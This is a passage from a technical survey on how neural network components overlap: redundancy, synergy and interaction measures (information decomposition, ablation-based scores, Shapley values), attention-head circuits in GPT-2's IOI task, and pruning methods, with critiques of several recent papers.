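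A perfectly dormant backup is harder to explain. In the network from the proof, the gradient with respect to b is zero whenever the primary path works. If that path worked on every training example, gradient descent would neither build nor maintain b. Such a component could exist only if it were useful on other inputs. For instance, a head might copy names in sentences where the usual name movers attend elsewhere. A head that looks dormant on IOI prompts should therefore have measurable effects somewhere in ordinary text, and researchers could check this by ablating it there.

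## Splitting a contribution into unique, redundant and synergistic parts

The interaction between two components is a single number, so redundancy in one respect and dependency in another can cancel. Researchers have therefore looked for measures that report the two separately, alongside each component's unique contribution. Some apply information theory to recordings of the intact network, while others remove components in many combinations. Both groups use the word *synergy* for an effect that components produce only together. BOTH is the toy network with pure synergy, because neither pathway achieves anything without the other. (The same network shows pure dependency when researchers remove pathways instead of adding them.)

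### Mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy. If a variable Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy in bits is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times out of four has 0.81 bits, because its result is easier to guess. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing another variable, X, reduces the uncertainty about Y:

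I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the entropy of Y that remains for someone who knows X. Mutual information is zero only if the variables are independent, but it has no sign. A head whose output grows whenever the model is right carries as much information as one whose output shrinks.

### Partial information decomposition

In 2010, Williams and Beer proposed dividing the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts. The sources might be the activity of two heads, and the target might be the model's answer. *Redundant* information (Red) is available from either source alone. *Unique* information is available from only one source, so each source has its own unique part (Unq₁ and Unq₂). *Synergistic* information (Syn) is available only from both sources together. The parts have to satisfy

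I(X₁;Y) = Red + Unq₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Unq₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Unq₁ + Unq₂ + Syn

Suppose X₁ is the result of a fair coin toss, and X₂ and Y are exact copies of it. Each source carries 1 bit about Y, and both together carry only 1 bit, so the decomposition is 1 bit of redundant information and no unique or synergistic information.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two independent fair coins, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This function is called exclusive or (XOR). Either coin alone leaves Y at 50:50, so it carries 0 bits about Y. The two together determine Y completely, so the decomposition has 1 bit of synergy and no unique or redundant information.

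These two examples are unusually clear, because there are three equations for four unknowns. Subtracting the first two equations from the last gives

Syn − Red = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y)

The data therefore fix the balance between synergy and redundancy but not the amount of each. In the copy and XOR examples, the requirement that no part be negative is enough to settle the amounts. In most other cases, the researcher also has to choose a definition of redundancy. A common one is the minimum rule:

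Red = the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y)

Williams and Beer's own rule takes the smaller value for each outcome of Y and then averages over outcomes, so it never gives a higher redundancy than the minimum rule.

Both rules compare how much information the sources carry without checking whether it is the same information. Suppose Y records two independent coin flips. Each flip carries 1 bit about Y, and together they carry 2, so the natural description is 1 unique bit per flip. Both rules instead give 1 bit of redundancy, and the equations then require 1 bit of synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, acknowledge that the minimum rule can give redundancy between uncorrelated sources. They add that some properties researchers want from a better rule are incompatible with one another.

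The number of parts also grows quickly, from 4 with two sources to 18 with three and 166 with four. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition impractical for six or more sources, so studies of networks with hundreds of heads usually analyse pairs.

### A "synergistic core" in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied a time-lagged version of the decomposition to models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The procedure was:

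1. Give the model prompts from six categories, ranging from grammar correction to writing an emotional dialogue, and let it generate 100 tokens for each.
2. At every token, record the length of each head's output vector. This gives one series of 100 numbers per head and prompt.
3. For each pair of heads, calculate how much information their two current values carry about their two values at the next token.
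4. Divide this information into parts. Since information can be redundant, unique to one head, unique to the other, or synergistic both before and after the step, there are 4 × 4 = 16 parts. Keep only the information that is synergistic at both times and the information that is redundant at both times.
5. Average each head's synergy and redundancy over all its pairs, rank the heads on each, and subtract the redundancy rank from the synergy rank.

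The analysis of DeepSeek V2 Lite used experts instead of heads. Experts are parallel sub-networks, and the model activates only a few of them for each token.

In every family, the heads or experts with the highest synergy-minus-redundancy ranks were concentrated in the middle layers, while early and late layers ranked as more redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call these middle layers a synergistic core, after a similar pattern that three of them had helped find in the human brain. In Pythia-1B checkpoints, the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

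The difference between a head's synergy rank and its redundancy rank is only relative. These differences average zero over all heads, so every model must have some heads that rank higher for synergy than for redundancy, even if redundancy is larger than synergy for every pair.

Three experiments tested whether the highly ranked heads matter. In all four models that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested, removing heads in order of rank, starting with the most synergistic, changed the output distribution more than removing them in random order. They also added random noise to the parameters of a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when they added noise to the most synergistic quarter, less for a random quarter, and least for the most redundant quarter.

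In the last experiment, they trained half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and froze the other half. With reinforcement learning, training the more synergistic half gave better results than training a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations) or the more redundant half (by about 5). The standard deviations measure the spread between five training runs, so a large value does not necessarily mean a large gain in accuracy. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

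*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with the same measure. When Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic word problems, its most synergistic heads were in the middle layers. In Gemma3-12B, removing the most synergistic heads lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, and removing redundant heads had the weakest effect. But synergy measured from the MLPs' contributions alone rose gradually with depth instead of peaking clearly in the middle.

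### From recorded synergy to function

These ablations are evidence that the highly ranked heads are important. Riedl and Rosas go further and describe the synergistic core as causally necessary for capabilities that require integration. That conclusion holds only if the measured synergy, rather than some other property of the same heads, explains the damage. Their assessment is also not independent, because Rosas co-wrote both papers.

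Depth could also explain the results. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the comparison heads came from the whole model or from the early and late layers. If middle layers matter more for mathematics for some other reason, the results would look the same. Comparing the synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would separate the two explanations.

Limited damage from disturbing a whole group of heads is not evidence that the heads are copies of one another. This applies to the redundant heads that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues disturbed, as it does to the 50 heads that Kendiukhov zeroed in Geneformer. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues expected little damage because redundancy provides robustness, but the redundant heads may have copies elsewhere in the model, or they may contribute little to solving mathematics problems.

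Another difficulty is that the time-lagged analysis uses the heads' next values as its target, whereas Riedl and Rosas's own criterion for emergence requires a system to carry synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. The analysis also records only the length of the vector each head writes, so it can't distinguish two heads that write the same vector from two that write opposite vectors.

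The choice of redundancy rule could even make unrelated heads look synergistic. For example, two heads might never influence each other, and each might have an output length that is either high or low and stays the same at the next token. The target is then equivalent to two independent coin flips, which is the case that both rules misdescribe. One way to extend the minimum rule to the 16-part version is to take the smallest of the four links between one head now and one head at the next token. Solving the equations then assigns all 2 bits to persistent synergy and none to persistent redundancy, while positive and negative values for other parts cancel. Riedl and Rosas report that the study used the minimum rule, although the study's own methods section gives Williams and Beer's. If they are right, some heads may have ranked as synergistic because their output lengths were predictable over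 time and unrelated to those of other heads. Comparing the ranks with ordinary correlations between the same recordings would test this.

Even with the right target, information does not determine function. The table below shows the decomposition for the toy networks, assuming that each pathway works on a random half of the prompts, independently of the other. The sources are the states of the two pathways, and the target is the output. Values are in bits and are the same under both redundancy rules.

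| Network | Information from a | Information from b | Information from both | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EITHER | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |
| BOTH | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |
| SUM | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |

EITHER and BOTH have identical decompositions. Swapping the labels "working" and "not working" for the pathways and the output turns one network into the other, and mutual information does not depend on labels. The full recordings would distinguish the networks, because they include prompts on which only one pathway works, but the decomposition discards this information.

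SUM has the most synergy, although its pathways contribute independently. Knowing one pathway leaves the total uncertain, while knowing both determines it. Changing the redundancy rule would not remove this synergy, because the balance equation requires at least 0.5 bits of it. Synergy is also an unreliable sign of fragility, since EITHER and BOTH have equal synergy but only BOTH fails when it loses one pathway.

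The result also depends on the prompts. If both pathways always work on the same prompts, all three networks become the copy example, with 1 bit of redundancy. Riedl and Rosas distinguish *source redundancy*, which comes from correlation between the sources, from *mechanistic redundancy*, which comes from how the system combines them. The 1 bit here is source redundancy, because it comes from the choice of prompts. It would appear even in BOTH, where neither pathway can replace the other.

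### A pair score that cannot be negative

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) presents a score whose sign is supposed to separate synergy from conflict. The paper treats heads as players in a cooperative game and gives every group of heads a value. A group's *Harsanyi dividend* is its term in the Möbius expansion of these values.

After several simplifying assumptions, a group's value depends only on the entropy of where its heads attend, and the dividend of two heads i and j becomes

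H(i) + H(j) − H(i,j)

This is another formula for their mutual information, so it can never be negative. The positive values that Bouchaffra found for every pair in the first layers of GPT-2 and BERT therefore follow from the definition. Bouchaffra also interprets the values for BERT as high redundancy, although the paper's general theory defines a positive dividend as synergy.

The size of the scores may be an artefact too. Bouchaffra recorded the sequence of most-attended tokens for each of 500 mathematics problems and treated each sequence as a single symbol. If nearly every problem gives a different sequence, a head's entropy is close to the maximum for 500 examples, ln 500 = 6.215 nats (natural-log units). The joint entropy of two heads and their mutual information are then close to the same value. Nearly all pairs in BERT's first layer scored about 6.215, which suggests that the score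 reflects the number of examples rather than the relation between heads.

Three-head dividends can have either sign, but all were negative, which Bouchaffra takes as evidence of higher-order redundancy. The dividend for heads 0, 1 and 2 of GPT-2's first layer was −5.403. The same ceiling would explain this value. If heads 0 and 2 each give a different sequence for every problem and head 1 does not, the three-way formula reduces to minus the entropy of head 1. Every pair that includes head 1 would then have a score equal to head 1's entropy, and the lowest pair scores were indeed about 5.4.

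### Comparing a component's gains across contexts

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, use interventions to separate unique, redundant and synergistic contributions. They choose a set of components and ablate every combination of them. Let L(C) be the model's loss when only the components in the context C work. The gain from component i is the amount by which restoring it lowers the loss:

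gain of i in context C = L(C) − L(C with i restored)

Three of these gains define the decomposition: the smallest over all contexts, the largest over all contexts, and the standalone gain, for which C is empty. Then

U = smallest gain

R = standalone gain − smallest gain

S = largest gain − standalone gain

and U + R + S is the largest gain. A component has redundancy if it is worth less in some context than it is alone, and synergy if it is worth more. In the toy networks, with a loss of 1 minus the output, each pathway has the following values.

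| Network | Gain alone | Gain with the other pathway working | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EITHER | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| BOTH | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SUM | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the information-based method, this method distinguishes between all three networks because it treats the ablated state as a reference point. Swapping "working" and "not working" would change the result.

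With only two components, splitting a contribution into unique (U), redundant (R) and synergistic (S) parts gives little information beyond the interaction, because R − S equals the interaction and at most one of R and S can be nonzero. The two approaches differ when there are more contexts, because a component can then be redundant in some and synergistic in others.

But R can miss redundancy that appears only when another component works. In the earlier network that needs a and at least one of b and c, the standalone gain of b is 0 because a is missing. Its gain is 1 when only a works and 0 when both a and c work. Its profile is therefore (0, 0, 1), the same as for a, although c can replace b and nothing can replace a.

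Aghilar and colleagues also define scores for pairs, which do show this relation. For each context, they take the gain from restoring two components together and subtract the gains from restoring each one alone. The pair's S is the largest positive value over all contexts, and its R is the size of the most negative one. Here, b and c have R = 1 and S = 0, while a and b have R = 0 and S = 1. A positive value means synergy because this measure adds components. The interaction on removal has the opposite sign.

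### The proof with three-way XOR

Aghilar and colleagues prove with a small example that one signed number per pair is not enough. The inputs are three independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the target is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The model computes the target perfectly, and removing an input means replacing it with a new coin flip.

1. If any input is missing, the output is 1 half the time, so its average is 1/2. If all three are present, the output is the correct answer, 0 or 1.
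2. A pair's term in the Möbius expansion compares the average output with neither input, either one and both. This gives 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 0. Indices that report only this term are zero for every pair.
3. When the third input is present, the same comparison gives 1/2 if the correct answer is 1 and −1/2 if it is 0. Other indices average over contexts with and without the third input, which gives 1/4 or −1/4.
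4. The squared error is 1/2 on average unless all inputs are present, when it is 0. Each input therefore gains 1/2 in the context of the other two and nothing in any other, so its profile is (0, 0, 1/2).

Under the usual reading of the sign, the averaging indices in step 3 indicate synergy on half the inputs and redundancy on the other half, although the mechanism is the same for every input.

The proof applies the pair indices to the output but U/R/S to the loss, so it compares different quantities. An averaging index applied to the loss would be +1/4 for every pair on every input, and the change of sign would disappear. The effect would also appear in the three-way term of the ordinary expansion. Aghilar and colleagues say that the proof is not a general impossibility result. A simpler argument for separate numbers is that interactions with opposite signs in different contexts can cancel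 in an average.

In networks trained on three-way XOR, Aghilar and colleagues found that the U/R/S scores were up to 412 times as large as the pair indices. This ratio is hard to interpret. For the averaging indices, the values in the proof imply a ratio of about 2 on any single input (1/2 divided by 1/4), so positive and negative values probably cancelled before the division and inflated the ratio.

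Their tests on data with a known structure are more informative. One dataset had eight inputs: a redundant pair, a synergistic pair, a synergistic triplet and one input with a unique effect. Across five trained networks, the estimated U of each input correlated at 0.98 with the true roles, and the synergy of pairs correlated at 0.91. The method was weakest at recovering redundancy, the relation that matters most for interpreting ablations, with correlations of only 0.19 for single inputs and 0.26 for pairs.

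### Ten heads of the IOI circuit

Aghilar and colleagues then applied the method to ten heads of GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, few enough to test all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. They mean-ablated the heads left out of each combination, left the model's other 134 heads intact, and repeated the analysis with five sets of 30 sentences. Their loss is the negative logit difference, so a gain of 0.5 means that restoring a head raises the logit difference by 0.5.

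| Head | Role | Standalone gain | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.222 | 0.135 | 0.087 | 0.430 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.457 | 0.366 | 0.091 | 0.673 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
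| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.422 | 0.274 | 0.148 | 0.848 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.320 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.796 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

The S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads help in every context, since their smallest gains are positive. Their gains are also much larger in their best context than alone, as expected in a chain of heads that depend on one another.

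Aghilar and colleagues emphasise heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11, which have near-zero or negative standalone gains but substantial synergy. They describe these heads as nearly invisible to ordinary patching, but that applies only to patching that restores one head while the other nine are missing. In that setting, a name mover has no S-inhibition heads to direct its attention. Wang and colleagues had already found 9.9 and 10.0 with path patching in the intact model.

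Head 9.6 has a negative U: restoring it lowers the logit difference by 1.214 in its worst context. The value is clearly below zero across the five sets of sentences. Its sign agrees with Vaidvanathan and colleagues' finding that replacing this head's output in the intact model raises the logit difference. Head 9.6 is one of the three primary name movers in both Wang and colleagues' circuit and Aghilar and colleagues' tables, although Aghilar and colleagues relate the negative value to its role as a backup name mover. The negative name movers are a more likely explanation, since they stay intact in all 1,024 combinations and may respond to 9.6 by suppressing the answer.

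The head's R of 1.368 is also misleading as a measure of redundancy. If other heads fully duplicated head 9.6's contribution, its gain would fall from 0.153 to 0, and R would be 0.153. The other 1.214 comes from the head becoming harmful. Whenever U is negative, the formula for R adds this harm to the lost usefulness.

### Are heads with the same role redundant?

Aghilar and colleagues predicted that pairs of heads with the same role would be mainly redundant and that pairs from different stages of the circuit would be mainly synergistic. They report that both predictions hold. The table gives their average pair scores for the ten heads and for a larger set of 26.

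| Pairs | S, 10 heads | R, 10 heads | S, 26 heads | R, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

With ten heads, the values contradict the first prediction. Synergy exceeds redundancy for name movers and is about five times as large for S-inhibition heads. The paper's main text describes the S-inhibition pairs as mildly synergistic, but the caption of the same table describes pairs within a role as redundancy-dominated. With 26 heads, redundancy is slightly larger than synergy in both groups, by 0.033 and 0.010.

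The results fit the prediction for different stages better. Induction and S-inhibition heads have the strongest synergy, which matches the negative interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured when they removed heads with the same roles. The redundancy between duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 is also plausible, since both signal that a name has occurred twice. However, one figure must be wrong, because an appendix gives 0.193 as the largest difference between S and R for any pair, but the average difference for the four pairs of induction and S-inhibition heads is 0.380.

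The ten-head test may hide redundancy among name movers. All eight backup name movers stay intact in every combination, so they can compensate whenever a name mover is missing. This lowers the name movers' gains in all contexts, but R measures only differences between contexts. Each pair's scores are also extremes. S comes from the most synergistic of 256 contexts and R from the most redundant, so neither describes how the two heads normally interact.

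Extremes also tend to grow when a researcher adds components, because there are more contexts to search. The S of induction head 5.5 rose from 1.139 with ten heads to 3.016 with 26. U should fall, since every context in the ten-head test is also in the larger one, but for head 9.6 it rose from −1.214 to −1.061. Unless the prompts differed, the search through the 67 million combinations of 26 heads must have missed the worst one. The 26-head set also differs from the published circuit by including heads 5.6, 11.3 and 11.6 and omitting backup heads 9.7, 10.2 and 11.9.

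The 26-head results also show that separating R from S does not solve the problem of harmful components. Head 10.7, the copy suppressor, has the highest R, at 3.068. Its standalone gain is +1.052 and its smallest gain is −2.016, so it helps when the other 25 heads are missing but harms in other contexts. The standalone benefit makes sense if the model prefers the repeated name once the circuit is gone, because suppressing that name then raises the logit difference. Aghilar and colleagues also classify pairs of a negative name mover and an S-inhibition head as strongly redundant, with R exceeding S by 0.877 on average, whereas Vaidvanathan and colleagues' joint ablations of the same kind of pair pointed to dependency.

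## Ranking and pruning components that overlap

A profile of unique, redundant and synergistic parts keeps a component's contexts separate, but ranking components or deleting the least important ones requires a single score for each. Researchers use several scores, which measure different kinds of importance and disagree most when components overlap.

### Removing one, keeping one, and the Shapley value

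Let N be the set of components under study, and let v(S) be the model's performance when only the members of S work and the others are ablated. The *remove-one score* is the damage from a single ablation. The *keep-one score* is what a component achieves when all the others are missing:

remove-one score of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

keep-one score of i = v(i alone) − v(no components)

The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, also covers the contexts in between. Suppose a researcher switches the components on one after another and notes how much performance rises when i joins. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

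φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that leave out i

where n is the number of components. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For attention heads, *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) defines v as the model's score on a task minus its score with every head switched off.

Two components have only two possible orders, so the Shapley value is the average of the keep-one and remove-one scores. Each pathway in the toy networks gets these values:

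| Network | Remove-one | Keep-one | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| EITHER | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| BOTH | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| SUM | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value divides the output equally between the pathways in all three networks, so it doesn't show whether they duplicate each other, depend on each other or work independently. Reporting the keep-one and remove-one scores together does show this, because the difference between them equals the interaction.

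The case for the Shapley value is that it shares credit consistently. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) lists four properties that no other rule combines:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to the total.
- *Symmetry*: interchangeable components get equal values.
- *Null player*: a component that never changes anything gets zero.
- *Linearity*: the values for the sum of two performance measures are the sums of the separate values.

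Remove-one scores lack efficiency. They add up to 0 in EITHER and 2 in BOTH, although the output is 1 in each. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proves that leave-one-out scores cannot be Shapley values, except in a degenerate case.

With more than two components, a component may matter only when some, but not all, of the others are present. In the network that needs a and at least one of b and c, the remove-one scores are 1 for a and 0 for b and c, and the keep-one scores are all 0. Both tests miss b and c, but their Shapley values are 1/6 each, compared with 2/3 for a.

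*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) notes that calculating exact Shapley values for N heads takes 2^N evaluations, so it samples orders of the heads instead. To reduce computation further, it stops sampling a head once the sign of its value is clear and skips contexts in which fewer than half of the heads remain. Skipping those contexts gives too low a value to a backup head that matters only after most other heads have been removed.

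### Keeping one induction head at a time

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, compared removing one head with keeping only one in a small transformer. The model has two attention layers, no MLPs, and eight heads in the second layer. Each input shows two labelled images, then a third image from the same class as one of them, which the model has to label. Labels are random in every input, so the model has to find the matching image and copy the label next to it, as an induction head does. The trained model was right 99.99% of the time.

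Removing any single second-layer head made almost no difference to accuracy, except for head 3, which lowered it by about 1 percentage point. The other seven heads look idle by this test, but together they reached about 98% with head 3 removed. When Singh and colleagues switched off all second-layer heads but one, head 3 alone reached 98%, and some of the others also did well. A head's accuracy on its own was closely related to how much more it attended to the right label than to the wrong one.

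Singh and colleagues call the heads additive, but when measured by accuracy, head 3 and the group of seven look more like EITHER, because each is nearly enough on its own. The two descriptions are compatible, since contributions that add up in the logits can look redundant when only the top answer counts.

Keeping one head was informative here because the first layer stayed intact. Induction heads need previous-token heads, and Singh and colleagues found three in the first layer. Any one of the three was enough to lift at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. If the researchers had also switched off the first layer, each induction head would probably have scored near chance, as the pathways in BOTH do.

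They also trained networks with only one second-layer head active from the start. Every head learned the task on its own, but later than the full network did. The additional heads are therefore unnecessary for final accuracy, although they may speed up training.

### Scores from random ablations

Large models have too many components for exact Shapley values, but a regression can estimate an average effect for all of them at once. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call their version COAR. For one input, it works as follows:

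1. Ablate a random fraction α of all components and record the margin between the right class's logit and the highest wrong one.
2. Repeat this many times with new random sets.
3. Fit a linear regression in which the margin equals a constant plus the sum of the scores w_i of the components left intact.

They tested the scores by predicting the margin for sets of ablations left out of the regression. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, they treated 22,720 convolutional filters as components and ran 100,000 ablations per image, each zeroing 5% of the filters. The predictions correlated with the measured margins at 0.65 on average. The best of the four alternatives, adding up remove-one scores, had a correlation of 0.34.

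The second figure is evidence that the filters interact. If they acted independently, the sum of their remove-one scores would predict every joint ablation perfectly. Even a correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Some of that variation must come from interactions that no sum of separate scores can express, and some comes from error in estimating so many scores at once. The scores are still good enough for practical edits. Shah and colleagues used them to choose eight filters to zero, which cut the model's accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without lowering its overall accuracy.

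The meaning of the scores depends on α. Suppose a researcher ablates each pathway of a toy network independently with probability α. A pathway in EITHER matters only when the other is missing, so its score is α. The score is 1 − α in BOTH and 0.5 in SUM. When α is 5%, the score is 0.05 in EITHER and 0.95 in BOTH, close to the scores from removing one pathway from the intact network. As α approaches 100%, the scores approach the keep-one scores. At 50%, pathways in all three networks score 0.5, as they do with the Shapley value.

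Later work adds interaction terms to the regression. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, assign a coefficient to every set T of components:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| f(S), summed over all sets S

where f(S) is the output when only the members of S work. In the toy networks, each single pathway has a coefficient of −1/4 in all three cases. Only the pair's coefficient differs: −1/4 in EITHER, +1/4 in BOTH and 0 in SUM. A ranking built from the single terms alone therefore treats the three networks as identical.

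To avoid measuring every set, Butler and colleagues fit a sum of small decision trees to the results of random ablations and calculate the coefficients from the trees. They applied this to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three layers at a time, using multiple-choice questions on US history. They compared the heads this method chose to delete with those chosen by a linear regression without interactions and with the best of 5,000 random choices. Pruning with interaction terms gave the highest accuracy on new questions in the first, middle and last layers. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the fitted effect in deeper layers.

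This evidence comes from one subject in one model. The trees also build interactions on top of single effects, so they may miss relations like XOR, in which no component has an effect on its own. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their method does worse on such functions.

### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Overlap affects circuits as well as rankings. A circuit is *faithful* if it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. It is *complete* if it includes all the parts that matter for the behaviour, and *minimal* if it includes nothing unnecessary. These standards conflict when two parts are interchangeable, because a faithful circuit needs only one of them but a complete circuit needs both.

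A simple minimality test would also reject redundant parts, since removing either one alone does no damage. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues avoided this by counting a head as necessary if removing it mattered after they had removed some of the circuit's other heads.

Researchers test completeness in two ways. Wang and colleagues required that removing any subset of the circuit affect the circuit and the full model alike. Chen and colleagues, who sorted GPT-2 small's connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates, removed the whole circuit from the model and checked that the behaviour collapsed. The IOI circuit fails the first test on the subsets that a greedy search found, but it passes the second, because removing its 26 heads lowers the logit difference by more than its average in the full model.

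The standards give different results on a small network from Chen and colleagues. Inputs A1 and A2 feed an AND gate, A3 and A4 feed an OR gate, and the output is the sum of the two gates, so the intact network outputs 2.

| Circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output of the network without it |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 2 | 1 |
| A1, A3, A4 | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 2 | 0 |

The first row shows a smallest faithful circuit, which must include every AND input but only one OR input. The second row shows a smallest complete circuit by the removal test, which must include every OR input but only one AND input. Both kinds of circuit would have to include every input of an ADDER gate. Both three-input circuits fail Wang and colleagues' subset test. The first fails because removing A3 lowers its output to 1, while the full network still gives 2. The second fails because its output already differs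 from the full network's when nothing is removed.

Most automated searches for circuits use noising, which finds all AND and ADDER inputs but misses some or all OR inputs. How much it misses depends on the search:

- A search that estimates each connection's effect from gradients in the intact network finds neither A3 nor A4, because each has no effect while the other works.
- A greedy search deletes A3, sees no damage and moves on. It then has to keep A4. In the opposite order, it would keep A3.
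- A search that trains a mask over all connections also keeps one of the two, and the mask's starting values decide which.

Denoising has the reverse weakness. It finds all OR and ADDER inputs but only some AND inputs, or none.

Chen and colleagues therefore combined the two objectives and tested the result in GPT-2 small on IOI, year comparison and grammatical agreement. The combined circuits were more complete than noising circuits of the same size, because removing them harmed the model more. They were also more reproducible: for IOI circuits of 5,000 connections from the mask-training search, repeated noising runs differed by about 510 more connections than repeated combined runs did. Faithfulness was about the same, except with the gradient search, where noising alone did much worse. So Chen and colleagues describe the benefit as mainly theoretical.

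In the IOI circuits they drew, OR gates nearly always received inputs from heads with the same role, and AND gates from heads with different roles. This supports the idea that heads sharing a role are interchangeable, for which Aghilar and colleagues' pair scores gave only weak evidence. The number of OR gates is less informative because it depends on the search method. The greedy search found similar numbers of all three connection types, but the other two found far fewer OR connections because they select connections by their individual effects.

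Another option is to build redundancy into the definition. *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) defines a circuit as the smallest set of heads from which any K heads are enough to restore a chosen share of performance. Any set of exactly K heads would satisfy this trivially, since restoring all of them restores the intact model. The definition therefore also needs the paper's other condition, that the model does poorly when the whole set is removed. With K = 1, the circuit for EITHER contains both pathways, but the circuit for BOTH contains only one.

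### Why separate scores mislead when several components go

Pruning makes a model smaller or faster by deleting parts of it. Because it usually deletes many parts at once, a ranking can fail even if every score in it is accurate. Suppose a and b are duplicates that together contribute 1, u adds 0.6 regardless of the others, and a researcher wants to delete two of the three.

| Ranking by | Scores of a, b and u | Components deleted | Damage |
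|---|---|---|---|
| Remove-one | 0, 0, 0.6 | a, b | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | a, b | 1 |
| Keep-one | 1, 1, 0.6 | u, a | 0.6 |
| Remove-one, recalculated after each deletion | 0, 0, 0.6, then 1 for b and 0.6 for u | a, u | 0.6 |

The best pair to delete is u and one of the duplicates. The keep-one ranking gives this result, but it would also select u if only one component had to be deleted, even though deleting a duplicate would do no harm. Recalculating after each deletion gives the best result in both cases.

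Recalculating scores after each deletion can still fail when components depend on each other. Suppose c and d contribute 0.5, but only together, and two other components add 0.3 each. A researcher who needs to remove two components, and picks the one with the smallest loss each time, would remove the other two and lose 0.6. Removing c and d would lose only 0.5.

Interest in pruning attention heads dates to two 2019 papers. According to *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026), Michel and colleagues showed that many heads can be removed with little loss of accuracy, and used gradients to estimate each head's importance. Voita and colleagues gave each head a trainable gate and added a penalty that pushed the gates to close. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) reports that one head per layer was often enough in this early work, and that some heads had recognisable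 roles, such as tracking syntax or rare words, while a large share of the rest were dispensable.

The same paper criticizes such strategies for evaluating heads in isolation and ignoring overlap between them. This criticism applies more clearly to gradient scores than to gates trained together. If two heads are duplicates and the gate on one has closed, closing the gate on the other raises the loss, so training can keep one of the two.

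### Second-order pruning

The interaction between two weights also appears in a standard formula for pruning. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) gives its starting point. Near a minimum of the loss, the gradient is close to zero, so a small change δ in the weights changes the loss by about

½ δᵀ H δ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Deleting weights w₁ and w₂ changes them by −w₁ and −w₂, which gives

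damage ≈ ½ H₁₁ w₁² + ½ H₂₂ w₂² + H₁₂ w₁ w₂

The first two terms are the damage from deleting each weight alone, so the last term is the interaction. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which prunes weights to study a model's behaviour, concludes that two weights with small individual scores can have a large joint effect.

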